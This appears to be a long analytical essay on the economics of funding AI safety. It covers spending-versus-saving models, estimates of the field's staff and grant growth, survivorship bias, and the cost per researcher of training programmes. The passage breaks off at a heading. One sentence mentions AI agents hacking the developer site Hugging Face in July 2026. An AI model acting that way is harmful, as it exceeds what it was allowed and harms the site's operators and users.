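In the best plan, spending on recruitment rises by 5.96 per cent a year for as long as the model runs, even though the market returns 6 per cent and membership grows by 2.96 per cent. A movement in this position can't decide whether to recruit or invest by comparing those two rates, because membership growth doesn't measure the return on the last dollar spent on recruitment.

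That return follows from the draft's equations. A new member is worth $2,000 in her first year, and the amount rises by 3 per cent a year for as long as she stays. With 5 per cent of members leaving each year and money earning 6 per cent, her value today is 2,000 / (0.06 − 0.03 + 0.05), or $25,000. The movement should keep recruiting until the next member costs $25,000. At that cost, her first-year value is 8 per cent of the money spent on recruiting her. Adding 3 points for rising wages and subtracting 5 for the chance that she leaves gives a return of 6 per cent, the same as capital earns.

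If the next recruit cost $15,000, she would return about 11 per cent, and the movement should sell investments to recruit more people. If she cost $40,000, she would return 3 per cent, and it should invest instead. In such models generally, the best plan is to spend on growth until the marginal return on growth equals the return on capital. The movement still gains from recruiting, because many recruits cost less than $25,000, but the last one returns no more than an index fund.

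A movement that has spent all its money and can't borrow is an exception, because spending on the next recruit may still return far more than the market does. That may well have been true of AI safety when it had only a handful of donors.

The $25,000 figure also depends heavily on drift. A member would be worth about $67,000 if nobody ever left and about $15,000 if 10 per cent left each year.

### Why returns have to diminish

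The exponent of 0.44 means that doubling both the recruiters and their budget brings in only 36 per cent more people. If doubling both always brought in twice as many people instead, and each recruit cost less than she was willing to give, the movement could spend her contribution on further recruits, whose contributions would fund still more. Sempere describes the result as an almost instantaneous loop that "takes over the world".

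The problem already arises with an exponent of 0.5, for which the same calculation makes membership grow by 3.5 per cent a year. With wages rising by 3 per cent, the value of the members' labour grows by 6.5 per cent, which is more than capital earns. There is then no best plan, because it always looks better to spend one more year on recruitment before turning to direct work, but a movement that put off direct work for ever would achieve nothing. This is a more precise form of a point that Cotton-Barratt called obvious, that movement building cannot always be better than direct work.

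With Sempere's other inputs, the model works only if the exponent is below about 0.444. He used 0.44 and gave no evidence that real movements have that value. The 2.96 per cent growth rate is therefore close to the fastest the model allows, and is very weak evidence of how fast a real movement would grow.

The model's long timescale is another reason for caution. In one version of the example, spending on recruitment grows by 5.96 per cent a year and spending on direct work by 5.94 per cent, so nearly all the money eventually goes to recruitment, which Sempere compares to a Ponzi scheme. But at those rates, the ratio of recruitment spending to direct spending takes more than 3,000 years to double. His simulations, which run for up to 10,000 years, begin with almost every member earning to give. These results are of little use to someone who expects AGI within a few decades, and Sempere lists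 unaligned AI among the risks he left out.

### Why a patient movement stops growing

In the 2021 version, a patient movement's size approaches a constant while its capital keeps growing. Sempere explained in a comment under the post that people leave in proportion to the movement's size, but recruitment rises more slowly than the number of recruiters, and more money stops helping past a certain point.

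As an invented example, suppose 5 per cent of a movement's members leave each year and, even with unlimited money, it can recruit at most 20 × √N people a year, where N is its current number of members. With 40,000 members it can gain 4,000 a year and loses 2,000. With 160,000 it can gain 8,000 and loses 8,000, so it stops growing. If it somehow reached 640,000, it could gain only 16,000 and would lose 32,000, so it would shrink.

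The 2020 draft gave a different answer because it assumed money could replace recruiters without limit, so a movement that kept getting richer could keep growing. Sempere wrote that evidence from past movements could overturn the 2021 assumption. AI safety probably falls between the two assumptions. Money can pay for more fellowships, but the shortage of qualified people to run them, as at IAPS, suggests that money is a poor substitute for experienced staff.

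Sempere and Trammell define a patient movement as one whose discount rate is below r − γη, where γ is the growth rate of wages and η measures how quickly the value of extra direct work falls. With the draft's figures of 6 per cent, 3 per cent and 1.1, the limit is 2.7 per cent a year. The discount rate includes the yearly risk of catastrophe, confiscation or a change of values. A funder who sees an even chance of AGI within twenty years, and thinks her money will be useless afterwards, has a discount rate of about 3.5 per cent from this risk alone. She is therefore impatient by this definition, and the finding about constant size doesn't apply to her. *we need unhobbled donors* calls the discount rate on spending "extremely high", and anyone who agrees is even more clearly impatient.

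Dickens objected that the model allows for people drifting away but not money, even though donors can leave a movement and charities that hold money can change their aims. The reply was that this only lowers the return on capital, which doesn't change the main conclusions but makes it more likely that a given movement is impatient. That concedes quite a lot, because if 3 per cent of the capital drifted away each year, the limit would fall from 2.7 per cent to slightly below zero, and no movement that discounted the future at all would be patient.

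The model did change Trammell's mind about earning to give. In 2020 he had argued that it was still highly valuable, because a movement's ratio of money to people fluctuates and money would one day be scarce again. In the model, a patient movement eventually has plenty of money and too few people, so its members should stop earning to give. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* leaves out research that makes later recruitment cheaper, and people who join because the movement's direct work impresses them. It also assumes that members come only from active recruitment, although many actual members found effective altruism online. All of these omissions matter for AI safety, a field whose main product is research.

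### A deadline of unknown date

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model specifically for AI safety. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Besides money (M), the model has stocks of research (R) and influence over AI development (I). Research includes skilled researchers as well as knowledge, and influence includes personal connections and policy. Field-building can add to both, since training adds researchers and Cook and Corlouer count community building as a form of influence.

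If x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence, their best guesses give these equations:

- yearly change in M = rM − x − y
- yearly change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- yearly change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

c is the influence a dollar buys, which falls as more groups compete for influence. R and I combine into a single measure of preparedness, in which each can partly replace the other. The chance of success would have been 10 per cent if AGI had arrived in 2022, and it rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. For each year, the funder multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives that year and applies a discount for other catastrophes, then adds up the results.

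| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money set aside for AI risk | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Yearly growth of unspent money, at first | 20% | 5–40% |
| Yearly growth of unspent money, eventually | 8.5% | 3–15% |
| Gain in new research from doubling the spending | 23% | 7–52% |
| Gain in new influence from doubling the spending | 15% | 7–41% |
| Yearly loss of research | 3% | 1–20% |
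| Yearly loss of influence | 25% | 15% to almost all |
| Yearly discount | 2% | 0.5–5% |

These inputs are guesses, as Cook and Corlouer say repeatedly. They are Cook's, and Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Cook describes spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The model has about 40 inputs in all, and readers can enter their own in an online notebook. The $4 billion in starting money went out of date almost at once. It was a share of effective altruism's total wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, and his company FTX collapsed the month after they published. In the model, halving the starting money cuts the discounted chance of success from about 32 per cent to 22 per cent.

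The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year up to 2030. Where the text has more than one figure, the table shows the range.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(The dates are medians, so each column allows for AGI arriving earlier or later.)

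Cook and Corlouer thought actual spending was at most 3 per cent a year and concluded that this was too low. In the medium case with a 2040 median, the best plan does 15 per cent better than spending 4 per cent a year for ever. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it does less than 2 per cent better, so quite different spending rates can give similar results.

Even spending 12 per cent a year doesn't shrink the fund at first, because the unspent money is growing by 20 per cent. As in Sempere's model, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar left in the fund all have to be equally valuable. But here a dollar left in the fund grows far faster than the stock market. The 20 per cent reflects how fast effective altruism's money had been growing, partly because new donors were arriving. If those donors would have come however much the funder saved, the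 model overstates the value of saving, and the funder should spend more now. Cook and Corlouer tried a version in which new funders arrived from outside, but doubted that this would change their recommendations much.

Cook and Corlouer's results also depend heavily on their assumption that returns diminish within each year. Suppose a funder spends $10 million a year on research for ten years. By the second equation, she ends up with about 17.5 units of research. If she instead saves the same money at 20 per cent growth, she has $260 million after ten years, but spending it all in one year adds only 5.3 units, because the good uses for money in a single year run out. The same assumption counts against spending everything at once today. When Cook and Corlouer made returns diminish less sharply, the recommended rate of spending went up.

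The S-shaped curve explains most of the differences in the table. If AGI is likely soon, there is no later period to save for. If the problem is hard and AGI is further away, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. It can then be better to save until she can afford to reach the steep part. For the same reason, she should spend a larger share of her money if she starts with more.

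In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain and looked for plans that did well across many combinations. The best fixed rate was 4–6 per cent a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent after that. Cook warned that he had used few samples. Unlike the main results, the simulation also allowed some last-minute spending once AGI was clearly close, and he thought the best rates would be higher without it. For someone unsure about the inputs, 4–8 per cent is a better guide than the upper end of the 5–35 per cent range, which applies only if AGI is likely by 2030.

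After a quick read, Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone controlling the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of it has to consider how other donors will respond, which makes the problem a game and much harder to solve. He also found mistakes that he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of last-minute spending seemed to depend on whether the model counted money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that this mistake didn't affect the main results, because those results assumed no last-minute spending, but he hadn't yet worked through the others.

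Another reader suspected that spending at the recommended rates would do harm, perhaps by giving effective altruism a reputation for waste. The equations can't produce that result, because in them an extra dollar always adds something, however much the funder has already spent that year.

### When capacity grows by itself

Cook and Corlouer also built an alternative that is closer to the question of field-building. Instead of money, the funder has a stock of everything that grows, including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. She can use some of it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as putting safety ideas into practice on current AI systems or asking policymakers for favours. They call this "crunching":

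- yearly change in capacity = (growth rate × capacity) − crunching
- yearly change in useful direct work = c × crunching^0.3 − 0.5 × direct work

If capacity grows by 40 per cent a year at first and this rate falls towards 20 per cent, a funder whose median AGI date is 2040 or 2050 should use up no more than about 3 per cent of her capacity a year in the early years. If the median date is 2030, she should use 5–10 per cent a year. In either case, the rest should keep growing.

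Both models favour putting money into people and knowledge early. They appear to conflict because the funder in the main model spends up to 35 per cent a year, but much of that goes on researchers and connections, which the alternative model counts as part of the growing stock.

In the alternative, however, the field grows faster than invested capital because Cook and Corlouer assumed that it would, and this growth requires no spending. The equations therefore show how long to wait before using a field that is already growing quickly, but not how much growth another million dollars would buy.

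In the model, crunching peaks after the single most likely date for AGI. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting another year makes the field larger, and that this is worth the risk until the probability of AGI is falling faster than the field is growing. A funder who doubts that her field can keep growing by 20 per cent or more should start using its capacity sooner.

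### The rising price of influence

In the main model, Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 90 per cent as much influence in 2017 as in 2015, and 60 per cent as much in 2022. They expect the figure to fall eventually to 2 per cent, as more groups try to influence AI developers and more companies become capable of building AGI.

If a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, the price of influence rose by a factor of 1.67. That is about 7.6 per cent a year, close to what the stock market returns. A dollar invested at 7 per cent in 2015 would have grown to $1.61 by 2022 and bought 0.96 units of influence, compared with one unit in 2015. On these numbers, saving made little difference to how much influence a donor could buy.

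The result is sensitive to how much a dollar bought in 2022 compared with 2015, which nobody measured. If it bought 80 per cent as much, the price rose by only 3.2 per cent a year and saving was worthwhile. If it bought 40 per cent as much, the price rose by 14 per cent a year and the saver lost badly.

Influence decays, so a rising price alone doesn't justify buying it early. At the model's rate of decay, only about 0.17 of a unit bought in 2015 would have been left by 2022. A donor who cared only about her influence in 2022 would have done much better to invest the dollar and buy 0.96 units that year.

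Buying influence early can still be worthwhile in the model because it makes later influence easier to get, and because returns diminish so sharply within a year that a donor can't wait and buy everything at the end. Doubling the stock of influence lets each later dollar buy 23 per cent more. Field-building that trains people who stay in the field loses its value more slowly than a connection with a particular AI company, so the case for buying early is probably stronger for training than for influence.

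### Recent estimates

The 2026 debate over timing involves much larger sums. Manifund reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and replies that 30–50 per cent would be better. If the donor gives a steady share of whatever is left, starting in August 2026, when Manifund published its reply, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5 per cent a year and Manifund's is 10–18 per cent. Manifund's range overlaps with the range in Cook and Corlouer's main results, while MacAskill's figure is well below even the 4–6 per cent from the simulation. Manifund bases its figure on an argument about how much other donors will give, rather than on a formal model.

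*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) similarly argues that money influenced by effective altruism probably goes much further now than it will in a few years. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) tries to estimate how much money is coming. His scenario model starts with Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and narrows it to what might reach AI safety, based on how much of the wealth donors can sell, how quickly they give and which causes they choose. Cook and Corlouer's equations leave out money that arrives regardless of how much the first funder saves. Chuzeville's model could supply that missing input, though it doesn't calculate when a donor should spend.

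Under their guess about diminishing returns, if total research spending is ten times larger in four years, an extra dollar will then buy only a fifth as much research as it does now. An invested dollar would have to grow fivefold by then, or about 50 per cent a year, to buy as much research as a dollar spent today.

That calculation assumes the field will be no better at using money in four years than it is today. Cook and Corlouer think it may well be better, because funders can start new projects and build capacity to assess grants, but they kept diminishing returns constant to make the model manageable. Early field-building could therefore have a benefit that none of these models includes. If it trains the people who will run programmes and choose grants when the larger sums arrive, it makes other donors' money more effective as well as adding to the field directly.

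## How fast have the field's people and money grown, and why?

The growth rates in Cook and Corlouer's models were guesses. There are no official statistics on how fast AI safety grows, so the evidence comes from a few people who have counted staff and grants by hand.

### People

The best data on staff growth come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists the organisations that work on AI safety, when each one started and its estimated staff in full-time equivalents. McAleese had made a similar count three years earlier, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. Between the two counts, technical staff rose from about 300 to 600, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy rose from about 100 to 500.

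He also fitted curves to the 2025 list to estimate growth since 2010. The table shows his fitted rates, the rates implied by his two totals, and the return on the S&P 500 with dividends, before inflation.

| Series | Years | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Technical organisations, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 24% |
| Non-technical staff and organisations, fitted line | 2010–2025 | about 30% |
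| Technical staff, 300 to 600 | 2022–2025 | 26% |
| Non-technical staff, 100 to 500 | 2022–2025 | 71% |
| All staff, 400 to 1,100 | 2022–2025 | 40% |
| S&P 500 | September 2015 to September 2025 | roughly 15% |
| S&P 500 | September 2022 to September 2025 | roughly 25% |

All the staff growth rates are far above the long-run stock return of 7 per cent. But shares have done unusually well recently, and between 2022 and 2025 the number of technical researchers grew only about as fast as an index fund.

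The non-technical figure of 71 per cent is the least reliable. When McAleese published his 2022 count, one commenter went through the non-technical organisations and cut the total from 93 people to about 55, which would raise the growth rate to 109 per cent. The 2025 total may also be too high, because it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. McAleese also found that a straight line fits the non-technical data well. If headcount rises by the same number every year, its percentage growth falls over time, so "30 per cent a year" can only be a rough average.

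The fitted curve for technical staff has a different problem. McAleese didn't know how many people each organisation employed in earlier years, so he assumed that each had always employed as many as in 2025. His series therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. It has about 50 people in the whole field in 2015, but one reader who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Growth to today's 604 averages 28 per cent a year over ten years if the field started with 50 people, and 35 per cent if it started with 30.

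This also means that the curve shows when today's organisations started, weighted by their present size, and says nothing about when they hired. Adding up his list by starting year gives these totals:

| End of year | Technical staff | Growth on the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 154 | |
| 2021 | 264 | 71% |
| 2022 | 386 | 46% |
| 2023 | 522 | 35% |
| 2024 | 580 | 11% |
| 2025 (to September) | 604 | 4% |

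(The 2024 figure subtracts 25 people at three organisations that the list marks as closed that year.)

The numbers look like Tomasik's flattening curve. A commenter asked whether an S-curve would fit the graphs better than an exponential. McAleese replied that 2025 wasn't over yet, but that doesn't explain 2024. His method probably explains much of the rest of the slowdown. An organisation that opened in 2021 has had four years to hire, and he counts all of those hires under 2021, while one that opened in 2024 is still small and he may have missed it. If he repeats the count in 2028, the 2024 figure will probably be higher. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the field is running out of recruits, though the list can't rule that out.

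Estimates of the field's past size have been revised upward. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he put the 2016 figure at more than 100. One reader inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent, because each new count finds people who had been there for years. McAleese attributed part of the revision to a change of method, since his older model assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person. The count omits many Chinese groups and people in universities who work on safety without calling it that. It lists 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but someone who works there thought 18 was closer. Such omissions make the field look considerably smaller than it is, but they don't affect its estimated growth rate as long as the missing share stays about the same.

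Measures of interest have grown faster than measures of employment. The number of researchers who label themselves "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, about 88 per cent a year, though anyone can add a label without changing what they work on. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) reports that applications to the MATS fellowship were growing by 80 per cent a year while the research talent it placed grew by 25 per cent. At those rates, applications would rise nearly sixfold in three years and placements would roughly double. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers was holding back hiring even where there was money. In that case, spending more to attract applicants would add little to the headcount.

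Growth figures for the effective altruism movement cover a longer period and are less encouraging. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Carey described growth slowing from over 50 per cent a year to about 10 per cent within a decade. This rests on one person's rough figures, but it shows that a growth rate measured over a few good years can be a poor guide to the next ten.

### Money given each year

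A funder can measure the field's money as the grants it receives each year or as the wealth that donors intend to give. Wealth is closer to what the models need, but grants are easier to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
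| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | at least $50 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

The total more than triples in a year. According to the bulletin's footnotes, many of the figures are guesses. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview is double what Longview gave in the first six months. Some money is also counted twice because one funder passed it to another.

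Large multi-year grants also inflate the total for the year in which they are committed. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists, among other grants, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these add about $138 million to that year's total, but only about $58 million to what the two organisations can spend each year. If Coefficient Giving made no new grants to either next year, the series would fall steeply while both kept growing.

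*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) had a similar problem. It first concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022. Readers pointed out that the data left out several growing funders, and that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Adding more sources removed the decline, and the update withdrew the conclusion. The additions also made recent years hard to compare with earlier ones, so the corrected series doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

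Even when a rise in grants is measured accurately, it can come from an existing donor spending faster. According to the news site TNW, Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, nearly all of it from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that its total giving across all causes grew by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, including over $200 million from other donors. Those donors gave more than twice as much as the year before, but still only a fifth of the total.

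New donors matter more to the claim that field-building compounds than faster spending by existing donors does. The *AI safety funder bulletin* finds few new donors. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders it covers have all been in the field for a long time, and AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has given $30–40 million a year in recent years with no clear upward trend. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86 per cent of the fund's 2025 grant money went to AI.

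### Committed wealth, with and without FTX

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2021 that the wealth behind effective altruism had grown by 37 per cent a year since 2015, to about $46 billion. A year later, Cook and Corlouer, who cite him, estimated that it had grown from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. They gave the growth rate as 21 per cent a year, which is why they used 20 per cent in the model.

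The annual growth rate of 21 per cent is slightly too high. Growing from 10 to 32.3 at that rate takes about six years, but the period was seven to seven and a half years, which gives 17–18 per cent a year.

A larger problem is that $17 billion of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost it when FTX collapsed. Without his money, the total grew from $10 billion to $15.3 billion, of which $8.2 billion was Moskovitz's and $7.1 billion was everyone else's. That is growth of about 6 per cent a year, which is less than the 8.5 per cent historical return Cook and Corlouer assume for the S&P 500, and less than the roughly 11 per cent a year the index returned with dividends between mid-2015 and mid-2022.

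| Start | End | Yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $7 billion in 2015 (implied by Todd's rate) | $46 billion at the end of 2021 | 37% |
| $10 billion in 2015 | $46 billion at the end of 2021 | 29% |
| $10 billion in 2015 | $32.3 billion in mid-2022 | 17–18% |
| $10 billion in 2015 | $15.3 billion, without Bankman-Fried | 6% |

All four rows describe the same movement over nearly the same years. Bankman-Fried is left out because a series in which one person holds more than half the money is very weak evidence of how fast money grows in general, even though donors do sometimes make or lose fortunes. Stopping the count in 2021 would have supported Cotton-Barratt's view that longtermism had far outgrown the stock market, and stopping it at the end of 2022 would have supported the opposite.

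The 6 per cent figure is just inside Cook and Corlouer's 90 per cent range. When they tried growth of 5 per cent, the bottom of that range, the best spending rate in their model was lower, though still higher than the community's rate at the time.

Comparing this series with the stock market is also odd, because most of the wealth was itself invested. Moskovitz's fortune rises and falls with the price of the shares he owns. When it rises, the field has more money, but field-builders didn't cause the gain, and a donor who simply held the same shares would have done equally well. Measuring what recruitment added would require separating newly persuaded donors' money from existing donors' investment gains, which none of these estimates does.

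### A growth rate is not a return

If an account grows from $400 to $1,100 in three years, its balance has grown 40 per cent a year. But if the owner deposited $200 at the end of each year, deposits made up $600 of the $700 increase, and the account earned only about 5 per cent a year.

AI safety grew from 400 people to 1,100 partly because donors, companies and governments paid for new posts every year. Many of the people who filled those posts would have come without any recruiting. To find the return on early field-building, one would have to subtract the growth that later money paid for and everyone who would have joined regardless. The remaining return could be well above or well below the market's. At least four other causes also contributed to the growth in those years.

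ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, brought AI to wide public attention. Technical safety organisations that started by the end of that year employ 361 of the 604 people on McAleese's technical list. ChatGPT can't explain why those organisations exist, but it may explain why many of them are now so large. Its timing fits the growth in policy work better. McAleese sees non-technical growth speeding up around 2023, and organisations that have started since then employ about 40 per cent of the people on the non-technical list. A survey asking people in the field when and why they first took an interest in AI risk could help. Dated employment records would also help by showing whether existing organisations began hiring faster in 2023.

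AI companies hire safety researchers for their own reasons. McAleese counts 90 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but readers thought this was low. One put the DeepMind team at more than 40, compared with his 30. According to Kidd, the leading AI companies have been growing two- or threefold each year. A safety team that stayed the same share of such a company's staff would have grown much faster than the field as a whole, without any help from donors. It would be useful to know how many of these researchers had been through a course or fellowship, and how many had moved from a non-profit, since a researcher who changes employers within the field doesn't make it any larger.

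One of McAleese's readers estimated that research on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40 per cent a year, faster than technical safety research. If the chance of a good outcome depends on the ratio of people working on safety to people building AI, a safety field that grows by 25 per cent a year may be falling behind.

Governments began setting up their own institutes in 2023. McAleese lists 75 technical and policy staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at their American counterpart. These 135 people make up nearly a third of the staff at organisations founded since the start of 2023. Although taxpayers fund the institutes, leaving them out of the return on philanthropy might be a mistake, because earlier field-building may have helped to bring them about by supplying the arguments for them and some of their first staff. One test would be whether countries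 that already had a community of safety researchers set up larger institutes, or set them up sooner, than similar countries without one. Early hiring records would also show how much the institutes relied on people whose training donors had funded.

Three donors, Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, account for 93 per cent of the roughly $1.2 billion by which AI safety grants should rise between 2025 and 2026. Global health had no ChatGPT and no boom in research fellowships, but grants from the charity evaluator GiveWell are growing almost exactly as fast as Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The commitment in the title comes from Coefficient Giving. A decision by Coefficient Giving to give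 more is therefore at least as good an explanation for the growth in its AI safety grants as anything that happened within AI safety.

A sudden shock to one of these causes can sometimes help separate its effect from the others. FTX's collapse was such a shock, since it removed a large funder for reasons unrelated to AI safety. On McAleese's list, 14 technical organisations started in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024, so the loss of money may have caused a small dip. But ChatGPT, which should have sped up the field's growth, appeared less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so yearly totals can't show how large either effect was. Comparing organisations that had relied on FTX money with similar ones that hadn't would be more informative, because both groups were exposed to ChatGPT's release.

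Research on other global catastrophes, such as nuclear winter and the collapse of food supplies, grew out of much the same community as AI safety and had some of the same early funders. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* pointed out that several of the field's best-known organisations had shrunk. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster, had to cut back massively. If early community-building were enough to make a field compound, this one should have grown too. AI safety had the advantage of a subject that kept getting more important. The comparison is imperfect, since funders and researchers may have left these fields for AI. However, a quick check of Open Philanthropy's grants by the data's compiler suggests that the money for AI was mostly additional, because funding for other catastrophic risks stayed about level over five years.

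The best evidence would come from individual programmes that compare the people they accept with those they narrowly reject. Totals for the whole field can show that it has grown quickly, but we can't estimate the g in the formula from them.

### Fields that never grew

McAleese's technical list has 70 organisations, and only three are marked as closed, all in 2024. One of the three is MIRI, which closed its technical programme but appears on the non-technical list as an advocacy group. Three is suspiciously few closures for a field made up largely of small, young organisations that depend on grants. McAleese found organisations in 2025 by searching the web, with the help of an AI research tool, and then visiting their sites. This method probably missed some organisations that had closed years earlier and no longer had a site.

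Leaving out organisations that no longer exist makes growth look faster, because it undercounts staff in the early years but not in the latest one. His method gives 134 technical staff in 2018, which implies growth of 24 per cent a year up to 2025. If another 50 people worked in 2018 at organisations that have since disappeared, the rate falls to about 18 per cent. His assumption that organisations have always been their present size makes growth look slower, and we can't tell from the list which error is larger.

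The same bias affects the choice of field. People ask whether early spending on AI safety beat the market because AI safety grew large enough to be worth asking about. Someone may have funded workshops and fellowships in 2010 on a problem that remained obscure, and nobody has graphed its growth. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes how Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood Research, which OpenAI called on after AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. This is a good example of early money paying off, but journalists have little reason to write about grants from the same period that came to nothing.

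An invented example shows how much this could matter. A donor gives $1 million to each of ten young fields. One grows by 40 per cent a year for ten years and becomes 29 times as large, and the other nine fade away. Her $10 million has become $29 million, a return of about 11 per cent a year, which is better than shares at 7 per cent. If only one field in twenty grows this way, the return is just under 4 per cent, which is worse than shares. Someone who studied only the successful field would report 40 per cent in both cases.

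Nobody knows the real success rate for fields of research. Investors face the same difficulty but have partly dealt with it. Cook and Corlouer note that the S&P 500 is a successful index chosen with hindsight, and the worldwide return on shares that Dimson, Marsh and Staunton report, 5.2 per cent, is lower partly because it includes countries whose markets did badly. Research fields have no equivalent figure, so comparing AI safety's growth with the worldwide return means comparing one successful field with an average that includes markets that did badly.

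Survivorship bias is a serious objection to the general rule that funders should spend early on young fields, because they can't know in advance which ones will take off. It is a weaker objection to spending on AI safety in 2026, when the field has more than a thousand people and is in little danger of vanishing. But donors who give now can't expect the return the earliest donors earned, because part of that return was a reward for backing the field when it might still have failed.

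## What does one more researcher cost, and what comes back?

A single training programme should be easier to judge than a whole field, because its staff know what they spent and whom they taught, and can find out where those people went. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 such programmes publish. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. Programmes that estimate what would have happened without them mostly do so by asking their participants.

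Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. Funders may therefore know more than is public, but nobody else can check their work.

### Two attempts to count additional people

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into mentored research teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) of Arb Research to assess it. Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin traced 101 people from three camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published since, not counting the camp project. Crediting the camp with all 21 would be generous, so Holton and Yagudin excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, who had plausibly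 changed careers because of the camp.

They estimated from this that 5–10 per cent of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each additional researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

Everyone in the sample had chosen to spend several weeks on AI safety, so some of the eight would probably have entered the field without the camp. The estimate could also be too low, since people with experience in a neighbouring field can change direction too. Holton and Yagudin's survey doesn't reduce the uncertainty much. Only 24 people replied, about a tenth of all past participants, and four of them called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed no careers among those who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6 per cent. The lowest and highest of these rates, 1.6 and 20.8 per cent, differ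 by a factor of 13.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows a larger group, the 342 people BlueDot accepted at a cost of about £440 each, or £150,000 in total. Eighteen of them were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 were doing so roughly full time two years later. Of the 105 who entered the field in between, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in it. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course therefore cost about £1,400 for each person who entered the field, or £7,500 each if only those 20 are counted.

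This method at least uses what people wrote before the course instead of what they remember afterwards. But ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and someone with no interest in an AI safety career in January 2022 might well have developed one by 2024 without any course. BlueDot could have checked this by comparing the participants with the 108 of 450 applicants who didn't get an offer. The rejected applicants were probably weaker on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but it would still have given a rough upper limit on how many people the course brought in.

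BlueDot's newer claims are harder to use. Its website advertises that 25 per cent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of these roles or an explanation of how BlueDot counted them.

### ARENA and MATS

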